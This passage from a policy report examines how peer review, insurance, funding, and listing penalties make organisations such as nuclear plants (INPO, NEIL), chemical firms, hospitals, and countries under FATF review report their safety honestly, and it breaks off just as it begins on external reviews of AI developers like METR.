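The plants behaved much as the formula predicts. More honest audits raised p for all of them, but L varied from plant to plant. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to lose from an honest audit, and almost all of the reduction in pollution came from them.

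If L is zero, so is p × L, and any gain makes overstating worthwhile. Better reviewers don't change this, because the host loses nothing even if exposure is certain. Requiring the host to give up its gain isn't enough either, because L then equals G and the host still benefits on average unless exposure is certain. A country that inflates its JEE self-assessment faces roughly this penalty. If the visitors notice, they lower the score to what an honest country would have claimed, and the only further penalty is some embarrassment.

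A sincere host does not make this calculation, because it wants to know about its errors. Its self-assessment may contain three false claims because a manager misread a record or nobody tested a backup pump. If correcting a fault is worth V to the host, a review that finds the fault with probability p is worth p × V on average, minus the cost of the visit, even when L is zero. A confidential review with no penalties can therefore improve a sincere host and leave a dishonest one unchanged.

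A large L can even make things worse for the sincere host if it applies to every false claim. The host's staff would have a reason to hide their doubts from the reviewers, and p would fall. A penalty for concealment avoids most of this problem if the reviewers can tell a lie from a mistake.

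## Shared stakes among the organisations reviewed

A company deciding whether to overstate its safety may consider only its own gains and losses. In some industries, though, a disaster at one company also harms its competitors, because customers and governments lose trust in the whole industry. Competitors therefore have a reason to check whether a company's account of its own safety is true, and to press it to fix any problems.

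Suppose, using invented figures, that an industry has 20 equal companies and that a disaster at any of them would cost every company $500 million. One company could spend $50 million to cut its chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point. That would save the industry $100 million on average, but only $5 million of that would go to the company, so it won't spend the money unless someone makes it do so. The other 19 would save $95 million between them, so they could pay for a team of inspectors and still save money.

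Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists such collective action problems, in which each company does what suits it and all end up worse off, among the reasons companies take too little care. The number of companies in the industry makes a large difference. If the same total loss fell on 2,000 small companies, each would gain only $50,000 from the improvement, and most would leave the policing to others.

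### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. The accident injured nobody, but companies later cancelled nearly 100 reactors that were planned or under construction. James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave this figure in 2010 testimony reprinted in Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011). High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also led to many of these cancellations. Still, the accident harmed utilities that had no connection with the plant.

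The presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Industry leaders had already begun to organise INPO, partly because they hoped to escape stricter regulation by the NRC. They chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, as its first president.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of what followed. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". Afterwards the utilities understood that the public would judge them all by the worst plant, and that one more accident could close every reactor in the country. Rees argues that this fear turned a scattered industry into a community that could discipline its members, and he considers the result a surprising success. His evidence is unusually good for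 a study of such a private organisation, because he obtained INPO's documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility subject to freedom of information law.

Fear of shared disgrace can also encourage silence. Trout describes how other reactor owners pressed the owner of Three Mile Island to settle its lawsuit against the reactor's manufacturer. A long trial would presumably have made the industry's mistakes public. Companies that depend on one another's reputation want fewer accidents and less bad publicity, but keeping a fault quiet is often cheaper than correcting it.

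### A debt shared by every reactor owner

American law makes part of this shared risk financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, each large reactor now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If damage to the public exceeds that amount, the owners of all large reactors split the rest equally per reactor, regardless of who caused the accident. Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this second layer a system of industry self-insurance.

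The current limit is $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, of which an owner pays at most $24,714,000 a year. NRC (2023) raised the limit from about $131 million because the law requires an inflation adjustment at least every five years. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the pool, for a total of about $15 billion. If that were not enough, the NRC could charge owners up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

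If an accident caused $2 billion of covered damage, the insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners would split the other $1.5 billion at about $15.8 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors on the other side of the country would owe $158 million. In the worst case, it would owe about $1.6 billion, spread over more than six years.

The owner that caused the accident would pay the same $15.8 million per reactor as every other owner. If it had only one reactor, it would pay about 1% of the damage above the first layer. On its own, the pool therefore gives that owner less reason to be careful and the other owners more reason to watch it. But the owner would also lose its reactor, which is probably the greater deterrent.

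The pool explains only part of why owners created INPO. They shared liability before 1979, although for much smaller sums, without creating anything like it. They created INPO after an accident showed them how much more they could lose in public trust.

### How INPO applies pressure

INPO has no legal power to close a plant and relies mainly on peer pressure among chief executives. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the annual conference at which INPO's president takes the chief executives (26 at the time) into a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a grade of 4 must explain it on the spot, and those with weak plants usually describe what they are doing to improve them. At the larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a grade of 1.

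Rees called this "management by embarrassment", according to Stoneturn Consultants. It can also prompt other chief executives to offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. Such pressure would be hard to reproduce in an industry with several hundred companies, where most executives would never have met the one with the bad grade.

At first, INPO sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry. After five years, it was clear that some members were ignoring its findings. A group of senior executives led by Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, recommended tougher language and a numerical grade. INPO also began sending each full report only to the plant's owner, because Ellis believed confidentiality made people more candid. Together, these changes gave other chief executives less detail about a plant but a much clearer signal when something was wrong there.

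INPO starts with the chief executive, at the exit meeting. If the plant doesn't improve, INPO evaluates it sooner than usual and sends smaller teams to check its progress. If the chief executive is part of the problem, INPO goes to the company's board of directors. Ellis said that several times in its first 15 years, INPO had pressed owners into shutting a plant or delaying its restart.

The last step is to suspend a company's membership, which would also put its insurance at risk. Ellis testified that every company directly responsible for running or building a nuclear plant had kept up its membership since INPO began. INPO had therefore suspended none of them in three decades, which may show how strong the threat is, or how reluctant INPO would be to carry it out.

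### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of this escalation involved Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and partly owned. On 11 January 1988 Zack Pate, then INPO's president, sent a history of INPO's warnings to a committee of the company's board. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the history to the NRC later that month (Austin, 1988).

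An INPO team found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives at the exit meeting. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, INPO's lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", and INPO sent a special letter after managers responded defensively at the exit meeting. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to privately raise an error operators had made with the reactor's control rods. The NRC was also pressing the company, and its chairman met the chief executive in November. INPO raised the grade to a 4 after an evaluation that autumn.

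On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers the utility had hired to make its control-room staff more professional. They had told the utility's managers first, without result. The utility's investigation then gathered allegations that nearly every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the months before the shutdown. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

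In August, the board's nuclear committee asked Pate for his view of the company's recovery plan. He told the directors that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvement probably wouldn't last because the company's head office had not changed. INPO evaluated the plant again in September and gave it another rating of 5. In December, INPO asked to see the investigation files, and the company refused until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

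In a letter of January 1988, Pate pointed out that the company had removed or disciplined staff at the plant but apparently nobody at head office. He also asked the chief executive to show the letter to the company's insurer, the plant's other owners and the leaders of the NRC. The company's president resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by TMIA, a watchdog group.

The dates of the Peach Bottom shutdown suggest that INPO had less power than *Changing Business as Usual* claims when it presents the case as proof. INPO had been warning the chief executive for more than two years before the shutdown. The oil spill commission says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but almost 15 months passed between the exit meeting for Peach Bottom's first 5 and the NRC's order. The commission also says that INPO's concerns prompted the order, but Pate attributed it to the reports of sleeping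 operators, and he had no obvious reason to play down INPO's part.

INPO's teams had criticised the supervision of the shifts, but it was outside engineers, working alongside the operators on every shift, who reported how bad things were. Pate thought hiring these engineers had probably made the operators behave worse, because the operators resented them. He advised the company to use fewer monitors from outside the normal chain of command. He may have been right about the resentment, but without the engineers the NRC might not have learned of the problem for some time.

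The NRC and INPO needed each other here. INPO's warnings had not stopped the reactors, and the NRC's order had not removed anyone at head office. Once the plant was shut and losing money, the directors had much more reason to listen to Pate.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of commitments on health, safety and the environment. It began in Canada in 1985, and American companies adopted it a few years later. The shared threat was much like the one that had led to INPO, but the American programme at first had no outside verification, and the trade association did not expel members that fell short.

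*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical companies inside and outside the American programme. Members did not improve their environmental performance faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A company could enjoy the reputation that came with membership while leaving the expensive work to other members.

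Two 2013 studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger complicate this result. They found that members' plants released more toxic air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while slightly higher emissions do the rest of the industry little harm. That would have led members to police accident risks and neglect emissions.

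The American association later required its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The research by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger covers the years before this change, so it can't show whether certification helped. An auditor who certifies a management system mostly checks how a company organises its work, and a company could pass without polluting less.

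The association can now expel a member for breaking the rules. *Changing Business as Usual* cites an analysis that found informal pressure from the executives of leading firms had helped the programme more than the formal power to expel. This may be true of the companies whose executives attend the industry's meetings, but the pollution results suggest that the pressure did not reach enough companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) offers another explanation for INPO's greater success, which is that INPO has an agreement with a regulator that can monitor its work and impose real penalties.

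### An INPO for offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission that investigated it recommended in January 2011 that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* sets out the commission's reasoning.

The commission thought that oil companies now had the same motive as the utilities had in 1979, because the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst members. The companies could afford such an institute, as BP's spending on the spill had shown. The government also had more power over them than over the utilities, because it manages the seabed and its oil on the public's behalf, so it could make membership a condition of drilling. Government inspectors were unlikely ever to match the industry's expertise, so peers could see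 things that inspectors would miss.

But the commission also saw reasons the model might not transfer. Nuclear plants stand at a limited number of fixed sites and use a few known designs. Oil companies keep moving to new places and adopting new technology, and they range from global corporations to small independent drillers. They compete directly, so they might not want a rival's engineers on their rigs. They also wanted assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. To address these concerns, the commission proposed that the institute employ its own experts as well as people on loan, protect trade secrets, and inspect the riskiest operations first.

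The commission's firmest condition was that the institute stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes technical standards for the industry and lobbies for it. An industry representative told the commission that the API's proposed safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost any operator could already meet. The API had also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system.

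The offshore industry's history casts doubt on the idea that a shared reputation is enough to ensure safety. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. These companies had the same reputation to protect in both places, so something else must explain the difference. The commission points to the safety cultures and regulatory systems in each place. The companies also promised to pay for research into cleaning up oil after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, but the commission found that they soon forgot these commitments as memories of the spill faded.

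The API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation in 2011. The center shares lessons from incidents and accredits the firms that audit offshore safety management systems. It does some of the work the commission wanted done, but lacks the independence from the API that the commission wanted. Membership is voluntary, and the federal regulator made outside audits mandatory for offshore operators after the spill. A company that stays out of the center gives up much less than a utility that leaves INPO.

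### WANO's weaker hold

Nuclear operators founded WANO in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, and it now has about 130 members. Its members share a risk across borders. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the German government made its utilities close eight reactors.

Operators in different countries, however, share the risk less evenly than American utilities do. A year after Fukushima, Blandford and May counted more than 60 reactors under construction worldwide and hundreds more planned. An operator whose government is determined to build reactors can reasonably expect to stay in business after an accident abroad, so it has less reason to press a careless foreign operator to improve.

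Blandford and May describe WANO as an advisory body and think INPO's model would be hard to extend worldwide because countries' laws, policies and priorities differ. WANO has no equivalent of the NRC behind it. If an operator ignores WANO's findings, only the regulator in the operator's country can close the plant, and not every regulator is independent enough to do so. The American liability pool also does not cover foreign reactors, so American operators owe nothing under it for an accident abroad.

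A low rating from WANO should still embarrass a chief executive in front of peers, but those peers are more numerous than INPO's and live under different governments. Blandford and May also expect more competition in the world market for reactors and fuel, with new buyers that have never run or regulated a reactor. They suggest that governments tie trade in nuclear technology to safety standards and that investors and insurers help countries learn from one another. Both ideas would give peer reviewers some of the outside support that INPO has in the United States.

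### What peers need besides a shared risk

| | Members | Technology | Direct competition | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 26 in 2010 | A few reactor designs at fixed sites | Little at first | One, able to close plants |
| Responsible Care in the United States | Many, of very different kinds | Varied | Strong | No formal part in the programme |
| US offshore oil before 2011 | From global companies to small independents | Varied and changing | Strong | Short of expertise and of rules for deep water |
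| WANO | About 130 | Every type of reactor | Varies by country | A different one in each country |

INPO had the best conditions in every column, so these four cases can't show which conditions were necessary. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) credits the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of government action. The chemical and oil companies also had the first two to some degree, which makes the third look important. Two narrower comparisons support this interpretation.

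The first comparison is between death rates in American and European waters. The second concerns the American electric utilities, some of which ran coal plants as well as reactors. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts how utilities defeated attempts to regulate the toxic ash from burning coal and offered a voluntary plan instead, and how the federal environmental agency then stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority was also a member of INPO, so it took part in demanding peer review for its reactors while it managed its ash without a strong regulator. Coal ash also threatened the industry's survival less than a meltdown did, so the lack of a strong regulator may not explain the whole difference between how utilities managed ash and reactors.

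The main argument for having few members is that each company then has more to gain from policing the others and can't hide as easily when the chief executives meet. Comparable technology lets reviewers apply what they know from their own plants. Drilling engineers also share a lot of knowledge, but wells differ more than plants do, so a company could more easily answer criticism by saying its own conditions were special.

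Direct competition seems to be less of an obstacle once a review body is well established. Most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost no customers by opening their plants to one another. INPO survived when many states introduced competition in the late 1990s. By then it had built nearly 20 years of trust, and its members had good reason to fear the consequences of leaving. A new body that had to recruit fierce competitors from the start would have a much harder time.

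A regulator can support peer review without repeating all of it. In its latest national report, the NRC describes how it accepts nuclear plant training programmes accredited through a process that INPO manages. NRC staff attend the accrediting board's meetings and observe some of INPO's evaluations. If the board puts a programme on probation, the NRC looks into why. If the board withdraws accreditation because of a serious safety problem, the NRC inspects the plant at once and can issue orders. The board can hold a plant to a standard above the legal minimum, and the plant's managers know that the NRC will hear about any bad failure and has the power to act.

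## Funding, insurance, market access and publicity

A finding has consequences for a host when it reaches someone who can raise a premium, withhold a payment, refuse business or send an inspector. For American nuclear plants, one such party is an insurer that the plants' owners run jointly.

### The nuclear mutual insurer

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay to clean up its site. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site to cover stabilising and decontaminating the plant after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides this insurance, according to an NRC summary. NEIL is a mutual company, so the utilities it insures also own it and bear its losses. It is separate from the pool that compensates the public.

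INPO says in its chapter of the NRC's national report that its members have told it to give NEIL copies of its evaluation reports. NEIL reads them for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wrote in *Changing Business as Usual* that NEIL could view the ratings at INPO's office at least once a year but received no copies. Having the reports probably helps NEIL set its prices, because a rating of 3 doesn't show whether a plant is weak in fire protection, which could lead to a very large claim, or in classroom training.

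Plants with top ratings pay lower premiums. The commission concluded that utilities have a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations, but it gave no figure for the discount. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns almost $1 million a day, so the discount would have to be large for its loss to worry an owner as much as a week's shutdown.

Losing the insurance altogether is a much greater threat. NEIL requires each owner to be an active member of INPO or to show how it will get equivalent oversight. No owner had tried the alternative by 2011, and the commission expected NEIL's board to discuss cancelling the insurance of any owner that dropped out of INPO. Since the NRC requires the insurance and nobody else sells it, that owner would have no obvious way to keep its reactor running legally. The threat of losing insurance gives INPO's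 power to suspend a member much of its force.

The owners also have a reason to want NEIL to be strict. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that NEIL can charge each member ten times its annual premium after heavy losses, although it has never done so. A company that pays $3 million a year could owe another $30 million because of a fire at another company's plant. NEIL has its own panel of nuclear engineers working on loss prevention, so it doesn't have to rely on INPO alone. But because it insures property and lost power, it has less reason to care about a weakness that mainly endangers the neighbours, such as a poor evacuation plan.

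Blandford and May write that investors also use INPO's ratings to judge utility shares, but they don't explain how investors learn ratings that INPO keeps private. The effect on insurance is therefore easier to believe. Blandford and May found no effective financial incentive of this kind behind WANO's reviews.

### Medicare and the Pandemic Fund

Few American hospitals could manage without Medicare funding. Under the 1965 law that created the programme, a hospital with Joint Commission accreditation counts as meeting most of Medicare's health and safety conditions, which officials call *deeming*. Other accreditors can obtain the same power from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and since 2010 the Joint Commission has needed CMS's approval too.

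A hospital that fails accreditation can still qualify for Medicare funding through a state inspection. State agencies reviewed almost a quarter of the hospitals that Lam and colleagues studied, and all of those hospitals treated Medicare patients. CMS has a stronger threat than accreditors because it can end a hospital's participation in Medicare, normally within 90 days, if the hospital seriously breaks Medicare's conditions and doesn't correct the problem. It seldom does this, since patients could lose their nearest emergency room. Usually the hospital writes a correction plan and inspectors come back to check it.

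A JEE brings in money differently, because donors pay to fill the gaps it identifies. Bell and colleagues describe how the country estimates the cost of its national action plan and then looks for funding at home and abroad. WHO runs a website that matches countries' needs with what donors are already paying for. Some countries have also formed partnerships in which one gives the other technical help.

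The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, makes this link more formal. It gives grants for epidemic preparedness to low- and middle-income countries. Its first round, in 2023, awarded $338 million to projects in 37 of them. Applicants use JEE results, along with their annual self-reports, to show where they are weak. The fund also uses the scores to track progress after it has paid.

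A country therefore has a reason to accept low scores before it applies for funding and to argue for high ones afterwards. If its laboratories deserve a 3 throughout, but it persuades the first team to give them a 2 and the second to give them a 4, the fund will see a two-point improvement where there was none. WHO's practice of agreeing scores with the host country makes this easier. There is no direct evidence that countries do this, and ministers may dislike a low score too much to ask for one. Still, a donor would be wise to check what its money bought, such as trained staff or faster test results, as well as how the score changed.

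### The FATF's lists

In a mutual evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a country first submits a written account of its laws against money laundering and evidence that they work. Assessors study the submission, visit the country for about two weeks and draft a report with ratings. Delegates from member governments debate the draft, and the FATF publishes the final version.

A country with many poor ratings usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries that have promised to correct serious deficiencies. To get off the list, the country has to complete an agreed action plan, and a team visits to check the work. Countries that aren't cooperating go on a second list, the "blacklist". In February 2021 there were 19 countries on the grey list, including Panama, Pakistan and the Cayman Islands, and two on the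 blacklist, Iran and North Korea.

The FATF asks governments to take special precautions against blacklisted countries, but grey-listing imposes no formal restriction on transactions. The penalty comes from how foreign banks and investors react. A bank that handles payments for a small country's banks may decide that the extra checks cost more than the business is worth, and close their accounts. Investors may treat the list as a quick guide to risk and move their money elsewhere.

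Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, measured how much gray-listing by the FATF reduces capital inflows. They studied 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Capital also leaves countries for other reasons, such as a rise in American interest rates, so they began with 2,842 possible control variables. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables of little use, to choose those that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with both sets as controls.

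The paper's main estimate is that inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, or $760 million for a country that produces $10 billion a quarter. The result depends on how many quarters around the announcement count as part of the listing.

| Quarters counted before and after the announcement | Fall in inflows, % of quarterly GDP | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 1.5 to 8.1 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 2.6 to 9.0 |
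| 3 (main estimate) | 7.6 | 4.6 to 10.5 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 5.2 to 11.2 |

A short period may miss investors who moved early or late, and a long one may include other troubles. The main interval shows the uncertainty about the average. Kida and Paetzold describe it as the range in which most countries fall, but individual countries could vary far more.

The estimate is surprisingly large. By the paper's comparison, only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. Listings also made up only 0.7% of the observations. The separate estimates for direct investment (3.0%), portfolio investment (2.9%) and other flows (3.6%) add up to 9.5% instead of 7.6%, another sign that the figures are approximate.

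A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), finds a smaller effect. It estimates that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same example, and finds a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the date of listing. Part of the difference may arise because Lagarda and Verastegui set out to measure what publication adds after banks have reacted to the evaluation, whereas Kida and Paetzold's main estimate starts three quarters before the announcement. The smaller figures, which would still alarm a finance minister, seem the better guide to the effect of the list itself.

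The damage also outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow returns after a country leaves the list, probably because rebuilding a relationship with a foreign bank is expensive. Private businesses bear most of the cost, even when the listing results from a government failure such as not supervising casinos. Kida and Paetzold estimate that loans, trade credit and similar flows fall by 3.8% of GDP for private borrowers and 0.9% for official ones.

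This pressure gives governments good reason to act, but neither study shows that it reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say so explicitly, and cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A parliament can pass a law within months, but training investigators and winning convictions takes years. The FATF's fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to whether the laws work.

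### Fewer routine inspections

Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has rewarded well-run workplaces through its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which exempt approved sites from routine inspections. OSHA can still inspect them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

To join OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), an employer submits a description of its safety system. Three to five OSHA staff then visit for about four days to walk through the site, interview workers and check the injury records. Volunteers from other approved sites do part of the review, and OSHA has called them "the backbone of VPP". The site then evaluates itself every year, and OSHA revisits sites at the highest level, Star, every three to five years.

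The exemption from planned inspections is worth little to an average employer. OSHA carried out 17,170 of them in fiscal 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025). The United States had about 8.6 million workplaces in 2009. Even if OSHA were responsible for only half of these and the states inspected the rest, an average workplace would get a planned inspection about once every 250 years. But OSHA concentrates on dangerous industries, so a chemical plant gains much more from the exemption than an office does. Chemical companies had more sites in the programme than any other industry in 2008.

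*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how OSHA decided which sites deserved the exemption. OSHA was trying to expand the programme at the time, and the number of sites had more than doubled in five years, from 1,039 to 2,174.

Workers died at 30 approved sites between January 2003 and August 2008. After a death, OSHA's regional staff were supposed to review the site's safety system and decide whether it should stay in the programme. GAO found no record of this in the programme's files for any of the 30 sites. Some staff may have acted without recording it, but GAO also read the inspection files and interviewed regional officials. It found violations connected with the deaths at some sites, including seven serious ones at a single site. Some sites that no longer qualified as exemplary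 had remained in the programme.

OSHA's headquarters also had not made sure that its regions followed up when a site's injury rate rose too high. The rates that sites reported each year sometimes differed from those that OSHA's reviewers found when they visited. OSHA had a particular reason to check the reported rates, because a site could lose its status by reporting too many injuries. GAO does not accuse employers of hiding injuries, and honest mistakes could explain some of the differences.

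It was not known whether OSHA's programme made workplaces safer. OSHA pointed to its members' low injury rates, but it had admitted them partly because their rates were low. GAO judged a study by consultants OSHA had paid to be unreliable because of its design and low response rate.

In August 2009, Barab ordered OSHA's regions to make changes in response (*Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, 2009). OSHA later acknowledged that the programme had stretched the agency's resources and made it harder to ensure the quality of applicants' safety systems (Safety+Health, *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP*). In July 2025 the Labor Department nevertheless announced another expansion, as part of a wider effort to promote "self-audits", according to Safety+Health.

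New rules took effect in June 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026) says sites must now adopt seven core elements of a safety system, where GAO had listed four. OSHA has also created an "Elite" level for sites that have kept Star status for at least 15 years and meet other criteria, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026). A long record is some evidence of good management, but given the failures GAO found, how much it shows depends on how thoroughly OSHA checked during those 15 years.

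### Confidential or public reports

INPO keeps its reports secret because its reviewers need plant staff to speak frankly, and a supervisor who expects his words to appear in a newspaper or in court will choose them carefully. In its chapter of the NRC's national report, INPO argues that if outsiders misused the reports, it would be harder to get information and to name weaknesses candidly. INPO also tells its members to avoid bringing its documents into litigation.

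Blandford and May similarly argue that people give honest criticism of a design or a way of working only in private, and that publishing ratings would invite misinterpretation. They defend INPO's compromise, in which each plant's rating stays private but its incidents and operating results are public, so outsiders can still judge what the plant did. This works best for problems that cause many small events before a large one, unlike a low sea wall, which produces no bad results until there is a flood.

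The evidence that secrecy produces candour comes mostly from people who run or admire confidential reviews. Davis-Besse, where acid ate through most of the reactor lid, offers evidence both for and against that claim. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor over safety violations and a cover-up, which suggests how much people will hide from a regulator that can punish them. But Blandford and May count the episode as a failure by INPO, which could promise confidentiality, as well as by the NRC and the plant's owner.

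The main argument for publication is that outsiders can't act on what they don't know. Inflows dropped suddenly on the day of a FATF listing, even though banks had already had months to react to the evaluation, which is good evidence that the public label itself has an effect. Secrecy also favours insiders. Kida and Paetzold found that money began leaving countries a few quarters before the FATF listed them, and they suggest that domestic investors knew more than foreign ones.

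Publication also lets outsiders check the reviewers. According to Bell and colleagues, 52 countries had completed a JEE by July 2017, and 27 of the reports were online, with the others in preparation. Researchers later used such scores to show that they predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly. Nobody outside the nuclear industry can test INPO's ratings in the same way, so the public has to trust the reviewer as well as the plants.

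American hospitals fall between these models. Patients can find out whether a hospital is accredited, but usually not what the surveyors found. In 2017, CMS proposed that accreditors publish their reports. It dropped the proposal within months because it might have conflicted with a law that bars CMS itself from disclosing most of these reports.

A middle course is to keep the report confidential but automatically send it to somebody with the power to act. NEIL receives INPO's evaluation reports whether or not a plant has broken any rule. The NRC receives much less, because INPO must tell it only about unreported breaches of federal regulations, and INPO first gives the plant's managers a chance to report these themselves.

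This duty does not cover dangers that break no regulation. For example, INPO would have no obligation under this policy to tell the NRC about a flood risk at a plant that meets an outdated flood standard. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described a broader practice, in which INPO notified the NRC of any serious problems it found at particular plants. NEIL could act on dangers that break no regulation, but the plants' owners own NEIL, and they might all prefer not to pay for higher sea walls.

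Automatic disclosure is better than letting reviewers decide case by case, because the host's staff know in advance what will be disclosed and can talk freely about everything else. Managers also have less reason to plead with the team leader, who has no discretion. The rule has to be narrow enough that staff don't fear every conversation, but broad enough to cover serious dangers that are not yet illegal. Reviewers of AI developers face the same problem when they negotiate what a company may redact.

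### When a review matters too much

A host with a lot to lose will spend money preparing for its review, and some of that spending makes it safer. For example, a country that fears the grey list may train more financial investigators, and the International Monetary Fund considers listing when it decides where to offer help. But a coach can also teach staff to give good answers about a procedure they never use. Reviewers can more easily tell real improvement from coaching if they watch staff handle a problem they haven't rehearsed, as INPO does in the simulator.

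Strong pressure also leads people to focus on whatever the reviewers score. This happened at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, when utilities devoted enormous effort to satisfying the NRC's rules. Thomas Pigford, a Berkeley professor whom Blandford and May quote, thought this work had made people complacent because they felt that so much compliance must make the plants safe. INPO tries to avoid the same mistake by discouraging box-ticking and not writing its reports as checklists. This makes its reviews less consistent, since broad judgements are harder to compare between plants and easier for an unhappy owner to dispute.

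Hosts will also bargain over a rating that is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Kida and Paetzold describe grey-listing as the outcome of a case-by-case process "subject to debate and repeated extensions". Some extensions are surely reasonable, because a new government may need time to pass a law. But the delegates who decide represent governments with allies and trading partners, so a well-connected country may get more time than an isolated one with the same faults. Publishing the evaluation limits this a little, since anyone can compare the ratings with the decision.

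Reviewers may also hesitate to trigger a penalty they think is too heavy. OSHA's regions kept unqualified sites in the VPP, CMS seldom expels a hospital, and INPO suspended none of its nuclear operators in its first three decades. A penalty deters a host from overstating its safety only if the host expects somebody to impose it. A $100 million penalty that reviewers trigger in one of every 20 serious cases they find costs a host an average of $5 million per case, half as much as a $10 million penalty they always trigger.

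Grey-listing is an especially hard decision because much of the lost capital doesn't come back when the FATF removes a country from the list. A delegate who is unsure of the evidence can't assume that the FATF can undo a mistake. Smaller penalties that rise in steps are easier to impose and to reverse. For example, NEIL can charge a plant rated 3 more than one rated 1, and lower the premium when the plant improves, without anyone at INPO having to decide whether to shut a reactor.

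## External reviews inside AI developers, 2025 to 2026

AI developers have let outsiders test their models for several years, but none asked outsiders to check what it had written about its own safety until one did in 2025. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of this work. It runs on donations and takes no fees from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

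METR's predecessor tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and METR has since asked people not to call that an audit. The testers could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never saw its final version. They had no right under a nondisclosure agreement to tell anyone outside the company what they found.

### Two rivals test each other

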